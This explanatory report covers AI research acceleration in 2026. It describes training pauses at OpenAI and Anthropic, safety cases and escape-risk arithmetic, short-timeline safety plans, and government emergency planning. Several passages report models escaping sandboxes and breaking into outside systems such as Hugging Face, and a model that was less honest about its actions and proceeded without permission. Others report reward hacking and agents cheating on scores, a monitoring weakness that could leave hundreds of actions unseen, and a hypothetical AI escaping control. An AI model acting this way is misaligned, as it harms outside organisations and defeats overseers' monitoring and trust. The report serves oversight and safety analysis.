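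The most concrete proposal had come eight days before the decision. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the first amendment, reports that Anthropic was considering a policy change to keep humans in control of frontier model development. The company did not expect that it could, for now, safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. A rule of this kind might reserve certain decisions for people, such as approving a large training run or changing how a model learns its values. Anthropic had announced no such rule by 12 November. Its plans for better security and complete logs of AI development were already in the policy in July, so the decision made them more urgent but did not add to them.

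The policy sets few deadlines that would require a fast response. Risk reports come out every three to six months, so after the August report the next is due between mid-November and mid-February. An extra analysis is due within 30 days if Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already described in public, but a forecast about future models doesn't trigger that deadline. Outside review adds further delay. METR gave its public verdict on the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice the earlier pace, 113 days would bring as much progress as previously took more than seven months.

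### Who decides, and what a decision costs

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is to elect most of the board. The Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report only because Anthropic had already agreed to the wider assessment. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

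The share sale gave Anthropic competing incentives. Companies can be sued for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, which favours disclosure. Investors may also welcome news that a company's research is speeding up. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amendment of 10 November also set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would value Anthropic at up to about $1.02 trillion. No public evidence suggests that the sale affected the judgement, but a prospectus is an odd place to first publish a safety finding.

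The weakness of the required action may have helped Anthropic to be candid. Under the old pledge, declaring the threshold met could have stopped a training run worth a great deal of money, so the company would have had a strong motive to insist that 1.97 did not meet a threshold of two. Under the new policy the declaration required little of the company, and Anthropic made it before its released models had passed the mark. A false alarm would also do little harm, since better logs and security are useful whether or not research is accelerating. But a true alarm changes little either. Anthropic could let an outside body decide whether it has met the threshold, which would allow it to restore a stronger action without the old motive to understate the figures.

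### Other places to draw the line

OpenAI set a more distant threshold than Anthropic but attached a stronger action to it. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement became "Critical" if OpenAI had a superhuman research agent, or if a generation's improvement took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024 and this pace lasted several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The threshold would come late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone had confirmed the trend. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection, so its promise had a weakness similar to Anthropic's.

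OpenAI's lower level, "High", applied once a model was worth as much to every researcher as a very good mid-career engineer would have been in 2024, and it required tighter security. The OpenAI researchers who preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer were roughly describing this level. A survey can answer this question quickly, but not very reliably. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 was closer to Anthropic's policy. It recommended security measures for two levels, one for AI that had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

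All three companies measure what AI can do or how fast research is going. A threshold could instead depend on how a company has arranged the work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Such a threshold might require extra safeguards before an AI system could start a large training run, alter the tests its successor must pass or choose research directions without a person's approval. Anthropic already has a rule of this kind for reporting, since its risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

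A company can always find out whether it has given an AI system permission to start a training run. A threshold based on that permission requires no baseline, forecast or estimate of AI's share of the credit, and the company can prepare safeguards before granting permission. However, research can speed up a great deal without crossing such a threshold. METR found that AI was accelerating Anthropic's work mainly by helping the people who still directed it, so a rule about autonomy might have given no warning in 2026. An inspector could test whether people still read what they approve by secretly adding flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many are approved.

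## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A threshold only helps if the company that set it is able and willing to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for good results. Each task comes with an environment, which includes the tools the model may use and the rules for grading its work. Models run code in a sandbox, a computer system that is meant to be isolated from everything else.

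| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet | Its agents broke into other companies' systems | From about 20 July, with work restored case by case | Work without those tools |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | The break-ins, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress | Two weeks | Other research and customer products |
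| OpenAI: internal work on Astra | Astra's hacking ability | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | Work that met stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | As for the two-week pause | Until 28 August | Smaller runs |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Security tests |
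| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Cancelled in late September | Work on the same base model |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Claude models broke into real systems | Resumed by 31 August | Most other work |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | The same break-ins | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | Other RL training |

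### OpenAI's summer pauses

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs relied on after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services.

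A second problem concerned Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Early evidence suggested that Astra might find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, a capability that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates as "Critical". On 7 August, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause. It does not give the pause's start or end date or say who ordered it.

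OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements for its training environment were in place by then. OpenAI wrote these requirements itself and reported no outside check that it had met them. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. Its only published figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity being monitored. If the models in a training run need 1,000 chips to do their practice tasks, monitoring them takes about 200 more. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release but kept working on its products for customers.

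### The September pause and the cancelled release

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI said it resumed RL training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October.

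The halt covered internal use, so it interrupted AI's contribution to research more directly than the two-week pause had. Staff could not delegate experiments to the newest models, though they may still have had access to older ones.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It reported that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but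 they had not verified this by 22 October.

OpenAI decided separately to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI kept the pretrained base model and hoped to give it more RL training. It had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

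### Anthropic's pauses in August

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside organisations had to halt cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and Anthropic briefly halted its own evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it did not say who made the decision, and it gave no estimate of the cost.

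Both kinds of evaluation were running again by 31 August. Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes, and asked outside testers to commit to a list of precautions. Most RL training had also resumed. The remaining environments still needed a manual review or a better version of the monitor.

Stopping evaluations has a drawback that stopping training does not, because evaluations measure how dangerous a model is. If a company stops them while training continues, it knows less and less about a model that is becoming more capable. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it stopped work in its research clusters, and responded by moving safety research to the newly secured systems first.

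### How fast a company can stop

OpenAI's monitors flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, the agents were out of their sandbox for more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. The replay is weaker evidence than the September response because OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like.

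OpenAI's rules also make pausing the default. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams should then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家 reports that a newer control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding how to respond.

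These figures come from OpenAI, but they fit the dates of the September pause, which apparently began on the day of the incident. METR needed 12 weeks to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving. A company that wanted to respond to faster research would spend far more time gathering evidence than stopping training.

Short pauses do little to the average pace, though. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. Suppose a company whose research runs at 2x stops everything for 25 days in a year. Its average pace falls to

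2 × (365 − 25)/365 = 1.86x.

It would have to stop for half the year to get back to 1x. The real effect was probably smaller, because OpenAI let much of its research continue and its staff could prepare experiments to run afterwards.

### Whether faster research alone would lead to a pause

OpenAI said rapid progress in its internal research was one reason it acted in August. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman went further, saying the company had paused because capability progress had accelerated significantly. But the break-ins and the warning about Astra came within the same few weeks, and OpenAI didn't publish how fast research would have to move to trigger a pause, so outsiders can't tell whether speed alone would have been enough.

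Some pauses followed problems with a model's behavior rather than a break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly.

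Anthropic's freeze in April is the closest example of a lab responding to research speed. Its staff were creating RL environments faster than its systems could vet them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them. In a separate security effort that spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

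Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments because its checks had fallen behind the work. This was expensive, and no outside incident had forced it. But Anthropic did not report stopping RL training altogether, and it described the freeze publicly only at the end of August. Companies choose which pauses to disclose, and they have little reason to publicise times when their checks fell behind and they carried on.

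In November, Anthropic met its threshold for accelerated research but did not announce a pause in the next two days. Its policy did not require one, and two days is a short time, though OpenAI had taken less time to pause in September. The events of 2026 are good evidence that both companies can pause quickly, but weak evidence that either would do so because of faster research alone.

Part of the difference is that engineers know what to fix after a security failure. They repair the sandbox, test it and restart. If the problem is that research is moving too fast, it will be moving just as fast after an 11-day pause, so the company needs some other condition for restarting. Companies also have a stronger incentive to pause after a security failure. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each further incident would add to that list. Faster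 research has no such immediate victims, and it helps a company compete. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing its most capable models puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it now wants developers to adopt common rules.

### Requiring a safety case before training continues

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, whether or not there has been an incident. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea to training, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024)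 had already discussed such arguments for decisions about both developing and deploying AI.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to make a safety case, showing that a training run is acceptably safe, before going ahead with it. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which somebody has to show that a run is dangerous to justify a pause. Such a rule would slow a company down even if nobody could agree on whether research had accelerated.

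The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model. They should also keep records that agents can't alter and use a monitor that can automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only RL training, so a model trained under them could still be unsafe for staff or customers to use.

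For example, suppose a run contains a million practice tasks, and the developer claims that the model will try to escape in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times in total. If the sandbox stops 99% of attempts, one gets through. If the monitor catches 95% of those in time, the developer should expect 0.05 uncaught escapes per run, or roughly a 5% chance of at least one. Over ten such runs the chance rises to about 40%, so a company that speeds up its research and trains more often needs better safeguards to keep its yearly risk the same.

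The first number, the rate of escape attempts, is the hardest to support. If a model makes no attempts in *n* tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without an attempt. After 300 such tests, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 attempts during the run and about five uncaught escapes. OpenAI reported that Astra made no attempts in simulations based on the July incident, while an earlier model tried in 56% of them. This is a large improvement, but it can't establish a very low rate unless the number of tests was very large. Even 30,000 tests without an attempt could be misleading if the model recognises when it is being tested.

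The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches 95% of the attempts that get past the sandbox. Those attempts are probably the cleverest, so the monitor may miss more than 5% of them. If it catches only half, the expected number of uncaught escapes rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions it will operate in. A boundary around OpenAI's own computers would have left out Hugging Face, and a safety case that assumed a model had no internet access would have been wrong on 20 September. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

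In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a version of this pacing in which outside auditors can halt development if a company's argument for deploying a model doesn't convince them. He objects that this may stop a company too late, and that deployment is only one source of danger, since thieves could also steal the company's research methods. OpenAI's proposal to require a safety case before training partly addresses this objection because the check comes earlier, but it would do little about theft unless the case also covered the company's security.

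Westover's other, more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The decision would then rest on judgement, and a company under pressure to continue could obtain approval for a dangerous run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, agrees with OpenAI that risks now arise during development. But it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

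Even an imperfect safety case would take time to prepare, which could limit acceleration. Suppose a company needs eight weeks to develop and train each model and four weeks to prepare and review the safety case, 12 weeks in all. If AI halves the development and training time, the cycle falls to eight weeks, a speedup of 1.5x instead of 2x. The cycle could never be shorter than four weeks, however fast the research became, so the speedup could not exceed 3x. This limit would disappear if the company let AI write and review the safety cases, or if managers shortened the review whenever a competitor was about to release a model.

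IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process and expected its measures to slow releases. Outsiders could learn whether the process was working if OpenAI published each safety case's estimated chance of an escape and the number of escapes that followed. If the estimates were 5% per run and models escaped in two of the next four runs, readers would know that the estimates were far too low.

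## Plans for safety teams that have months instead of years

A company can halt a training run within minutes, but the safety work a pause allows takes much longer. A safety team with a three-year research plan can't count on pauses of a few weeks to make up the time it loses when AI research speeds up, so it needs a shorter plan.

How much time a safety team has depends on who supports it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political will they require. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives safety researchers ten years, and under Plan B the US government secures them one to three. Under Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety and then hands the work over to AI, perhaps clumsily. Plan D needs only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power. A safety team can't bring about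 Plan A or B by itself, so it has to prepare for C or D.

### Hobbhahn's plan for a three-month delay

People have been writing such plans for several years. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) imagines a developer called Magma. Magma's methods include reading and altering a model's internal state, and training deliberately limited AI systems that are less useful than its best models but less dangerous.

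Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that lists like Karnofsky's fell short of what the stakes required. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, considers what to tell a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will follow any advice that delays it by no more than three months. He thinks the company must achieve at least two things:

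- It must secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and its research secrets before its AI can replace a top researcher. If thieves copy the weights, or the model copies itself, nobody can guarantee that the company's safeguards will be used.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The company will rely on this AI to make the next one safe.

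To meet the second goal, Hobbhahn would keep models reasoning in text that people can read, even if ordinary uses then cost twice as much and high-stakes uses five times as much. Monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions would then be the main defence. If the reasoning became unreadable, the company would rely mainly on "control", meaning precautions intended to work even if the model is scheming. He gives lower priority to fundamental research, such as work on understanding models' internals, because it may not produce useful results in time.

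Hobbhahn acknowledges that he sets no limit on acceptable risk and doesn't know whether his defences would fail in the same cases. He also notes that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not accept the tradeoffs of readable reasoning either. One reply to his post called it reasonable to assume that governments won't react in time, but pointed out that this leaves out work that could get them involved. Another reply objected to his claim that skipping any first-priority measure would very likely lead to catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that skipping one would exceed the risk he was willing to take.

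### What has changed since the plan

Hobbhahn expected that by 2026 AI would reliably finish eight-hour engineering tasks and sometimes produce research good enough for a top conference. In November 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks of four to eight hours, though models do much better on METR's easily checked tasks. So his 2026 forecast was too fast for everyday work. But he expected AI that can replace a top researcher in 2027, which is close to what the AI Futures Project now expects.

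Other parts of the plan are now less realistic. Hobbhahn assumed that the US government and military would help protect the leading project, and that the public would have no access to its best models. OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra to customers, two months after the company's agents had broken out of their sandbox. After that escape, OpenAI would have weak grounds for claiming that a model could never copy its own weights.

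Safety teams can also rely less on reading models' reasoning than Hobbhahn hoped. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that Astra is harder to monitor for misbehaviour, and Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally used a model's private reasoning. Safety teams should therefore develop control methods now instead of waiting until they can no longer read what models are thinking. Monitoring has improved a great deal since Hobbhahn wrote that nobody had tried very hard to make it work. OpenAI's monitors caught the September incident within minutes.

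He also wanted everyone at these companies to put safety first, but doubted that they would do so in time. Changes at OpenAI support his doubts. In July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that the company had disbanded the team that assessed models for catastrophic risks. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and thought the company was not nearly careful enough, resigned (Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

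OpenAI's staff recorded much more safety work in September than in January, so these changes don't prove that the company is doing less of it. Merging the teams may even bring safety staff closer to decisions about training. But a plan that only a few people know can be lost when they leave, which is a good reason to write it down.

### Automated research on known failures

Hobbhahn's plan depends on AI doing most of the safety research. He imagines it doing 100 years of human work in less than one. The best evidence that AI can do such work at all comes from an Anthropic study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting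 a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

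For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

Raising a model from 40% to 70% on a test achieves half the possible improvement, a score of 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. If a method scores 0.5 on one test and 0.08 on another, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, compared with an ordinary average of 0.29. If it makes no improvement on one test, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gains little by improving only one test result.

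For all ten failures, the leading method also helped on a test hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each, and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

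This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was. The hidden tests show that the agents' methods work, but the size of their advantage over people is uncertain.

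Hobbhahn's plan requires AI to make its more capable successor safe, and a smaller experiment came closer to this. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some safety-related training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the early version's score on the same audit. The result also covers only the ten failures the researchers already knew to look for.

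A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents did little to avoid detection, so an agent that did more to hide its cheating could be much harder to catch. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

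### Open-ended research and the same model

Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

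The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But human graders scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

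An agent using a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems with the second question. Still, two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of the study's leaders were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was close. Developers have released better models since, but when recent models designed evaluations for METR, it found none of them useful, which suggests that the weakness remains.

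Two studies seem to conflict on how much human direction research agents need. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents a researcher's idea to start from, the agents did no better than those that chose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in directing research agents, particularly in forming ideas. But that study looked at the creation of new benchmarks, while Anthropic's agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen, so agents may need a great deal of guidance until somebody has defined success and little after that.

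### Why checkable work speeds up first

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it and adjust the training, but safety researchers can't test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to test something safer and judge how much they can infer from the result.

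AI can make these judgements worse even without harmful intent. If people reward an agent for research that looks correct, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in AI safety the first clear evidence may come after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

Large amounts of AI research can also create false confidence. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of failing to detect that a model is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If there is also a 10% chance that all five share a false assumption that makes them useless, the chance rises to about 10%, and further studies that share the assumption will hardly reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more errors than people do, because the agents have the same weights and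 training data. Consistent with this, 98% of the methods from Anthropic's agents for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique.

Safety may also improve more slowly than capabilities, even if agents are equally good at improving both, because some safety experiments take longer. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. A machine can run 1,440 half-hour experiments in 30 days, but only ten that last three days each.

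Suppose 80% of capabilities research is easy to check but only 40% of safety research is, and AI makes the easily checked part ten times as fast. Capabilities research would then go 3.6 times as fast overall, and safety research 1.6 times as fast. For safety research to go 100 times as fast, as Hobbhahn imagined, the part that AI does not speed up would have to be less than 1% of the work. AI can therefore help a great deal with known failures, but a team with months left should not rely on it to decide whether the next model is safe.

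### What to do when the schedule shortens

The following sequence combines these plans with the evidence on automated research. The last column shows whether each step comes from a source or is inferred from the evidence.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before an alarm | Agree with the company's leaders on what evidence would make them pause | Hobbhahn |
| Before an alarm | Start the security work that takes years | Hobbhahn |
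| Before an alarm | Write research proposals that AI agents can carry out later | Hobbhahn, as a tentative idea |
| Before an alarm | Build tests for failures that have none | Inference from the limits of Anthropic's study |
| Before an alarm | Write down how to respond to a failed safety audit | Anthropic |
| Before an alarm | Limit the number of retries, and rehearse the whole sequence | Inference |
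| First two days | Tell the company's decision-makers the new schedule and what the plan doesn't cover | Hobbhahn; the deadline is an inference |
| First week | Stop projects that can't produce anything useful in time, and move their staff | Inference from Hobbhahn's priorities |
| First month | Give computing power to monitoring first, then to automated work on known failures | Inference |
| First month | Brief outside experts in confidence, then inform the public | Hobbhahn; the deadline is an inference |

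The agreement on pausing should specify both the evidence that would trigger action and what that action would be. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research specified the evidence but required very little action.

Anthropic's "bumpers" plan from 2025 is a good template for the written response to a failed audit. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers quickly look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain why the problem seems intractable. But repeated attempts may eventually produce a misaligned model that passes the audit. If an audit misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and five attempts all produce equally dangerous models, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. A limit of two attempts would reduce it to 19%.

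A rehearsal could begin with a false report that the speed of research had doubled. The team would have two days to list the projects it would stop, and managers would have to say whether they would release the staff and chips. If the managers refuse, the team learns that it has Plan D rather than Plan C while there is still time to adapt.

Suppose a team of 40 people expects AI to automate research in 24 months, but the pace then doubles, leaving 12 months. The team might reassign people as follows.

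| Project | Time needed | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the company's own agents | 3 months | 6 | 16 |
| Tests for scheming | 6 months | 8 | 14 |
| Security for model weights | 18 months | 6 | 6, plus borrowed engineers |
| Fundamental research on models' internals | 36 months | 20 | 4 |

The security project can't finish in time, so the team would complete its most important parts first. Researchers who study models' internals may not be much use as security engineers, so the company would have to borrow security engineers from its product teams, as Anthropic did in the spring. The four people left on fundamental research would preserve some expertise in case of a false alarm and write proposals for AI agents to work on.

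Management needs to decide how much computing power to give to monitoring. At OpenAI's overhead of about 20%, a company whose own agents use 30% of its computing power would need another 6% of the total to monitor them all. Automated research on known failures is much cheaper. Anthropic's agents cost about $4 an hour each in model use, so running five for 48 hours on each of ten failures would cost $9,600, not counting the chips that trained the small models. People who can design a good test for a new failure are likely to be much scarcer than the money for these runs.

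Hobbhahn would tell the company's own decision-makers first, then outside experts, who bring different knowledge and incentives, and then the public. Telling one group at a time is slow, so a team with 12 months left should prepare all its briefings in advance. It should also brief senior policymakers, as suggested in the reply about governments.

How many people to move to urgent work depends on the chance that the shorter schedule is right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both this probability and how much good the work would do on each schedule. The sceptical reader in the forecasting example gives a 38% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Suppose urgent work helps only if that happens, and long-term work only if it doesn't. Moving one more person to urgent work is then worthwhile if it would do more than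 about 1.6 times (0.62/0.38) as much good in its own scenario as long-term work would in the other. The first person assigned to monitoring probably meets that standard easily, but the thirtieth may not, so even a team that takes the alarm seriously should usually keep some long-term research going.

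## Government emergency plans and the legal powers behind them

If a safety team warns officials about an acceleration, the officials need a plan and the legal power to carry it out. Emergency planners usually work through five steps: detect a problem, assess it, decide on a response, act and recover. Published plans for AI emergencies cover most of these steps. But they usually start from an incident, such as a cyberattack or an escaped model, and research inside a company can double in speed without causing one.

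### Three American scenarios from 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tests the US government's readiness against three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a company's AI already makes research two to three times as fast, and early estimates for the next model put the speed-up at tenfold. The safety team asks to slow down, but managers refuse because a less careful rival might get there first. Within days or months, the AI surpasses the company's best scientists and escapes control. In the second, a foreign government steals the weights of a similar model while its developer pauses to build safeguards. In the third, people learn to get around the safeguards of a model with public weights, and it helps them make biological weapons.

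The tenfold speed-up is still fictional, but METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for Anthropic includes the speed-up at which that story begins. Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, and these were the closest developments to them by early December 2026.

| Recommendation | Nearest development |
|---|---|
| Interview developers' staff regularly | METR, a private body, held about 15 interviews at Anthropic |
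| Staff a hotline with AI experts | A Pentagon official is to build a reporting system for companies |
| Place auditors inside companies | Anthropic opened its systems to METR staff, and other companies promised to hire outside auditors |
| Create an emergency preparedness office | The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, has 120 days to study the risks |
| Improve officials' expertise | The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report |
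| Write response plans with triggers | Federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies |
| Hold drills | A federal agency and RAND have both run exercises |
| Protect model weights | Mostly left to the companies |
| Give agencies clear duties | Four officials lead the task force |
| Coordinate with other countries | The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents |

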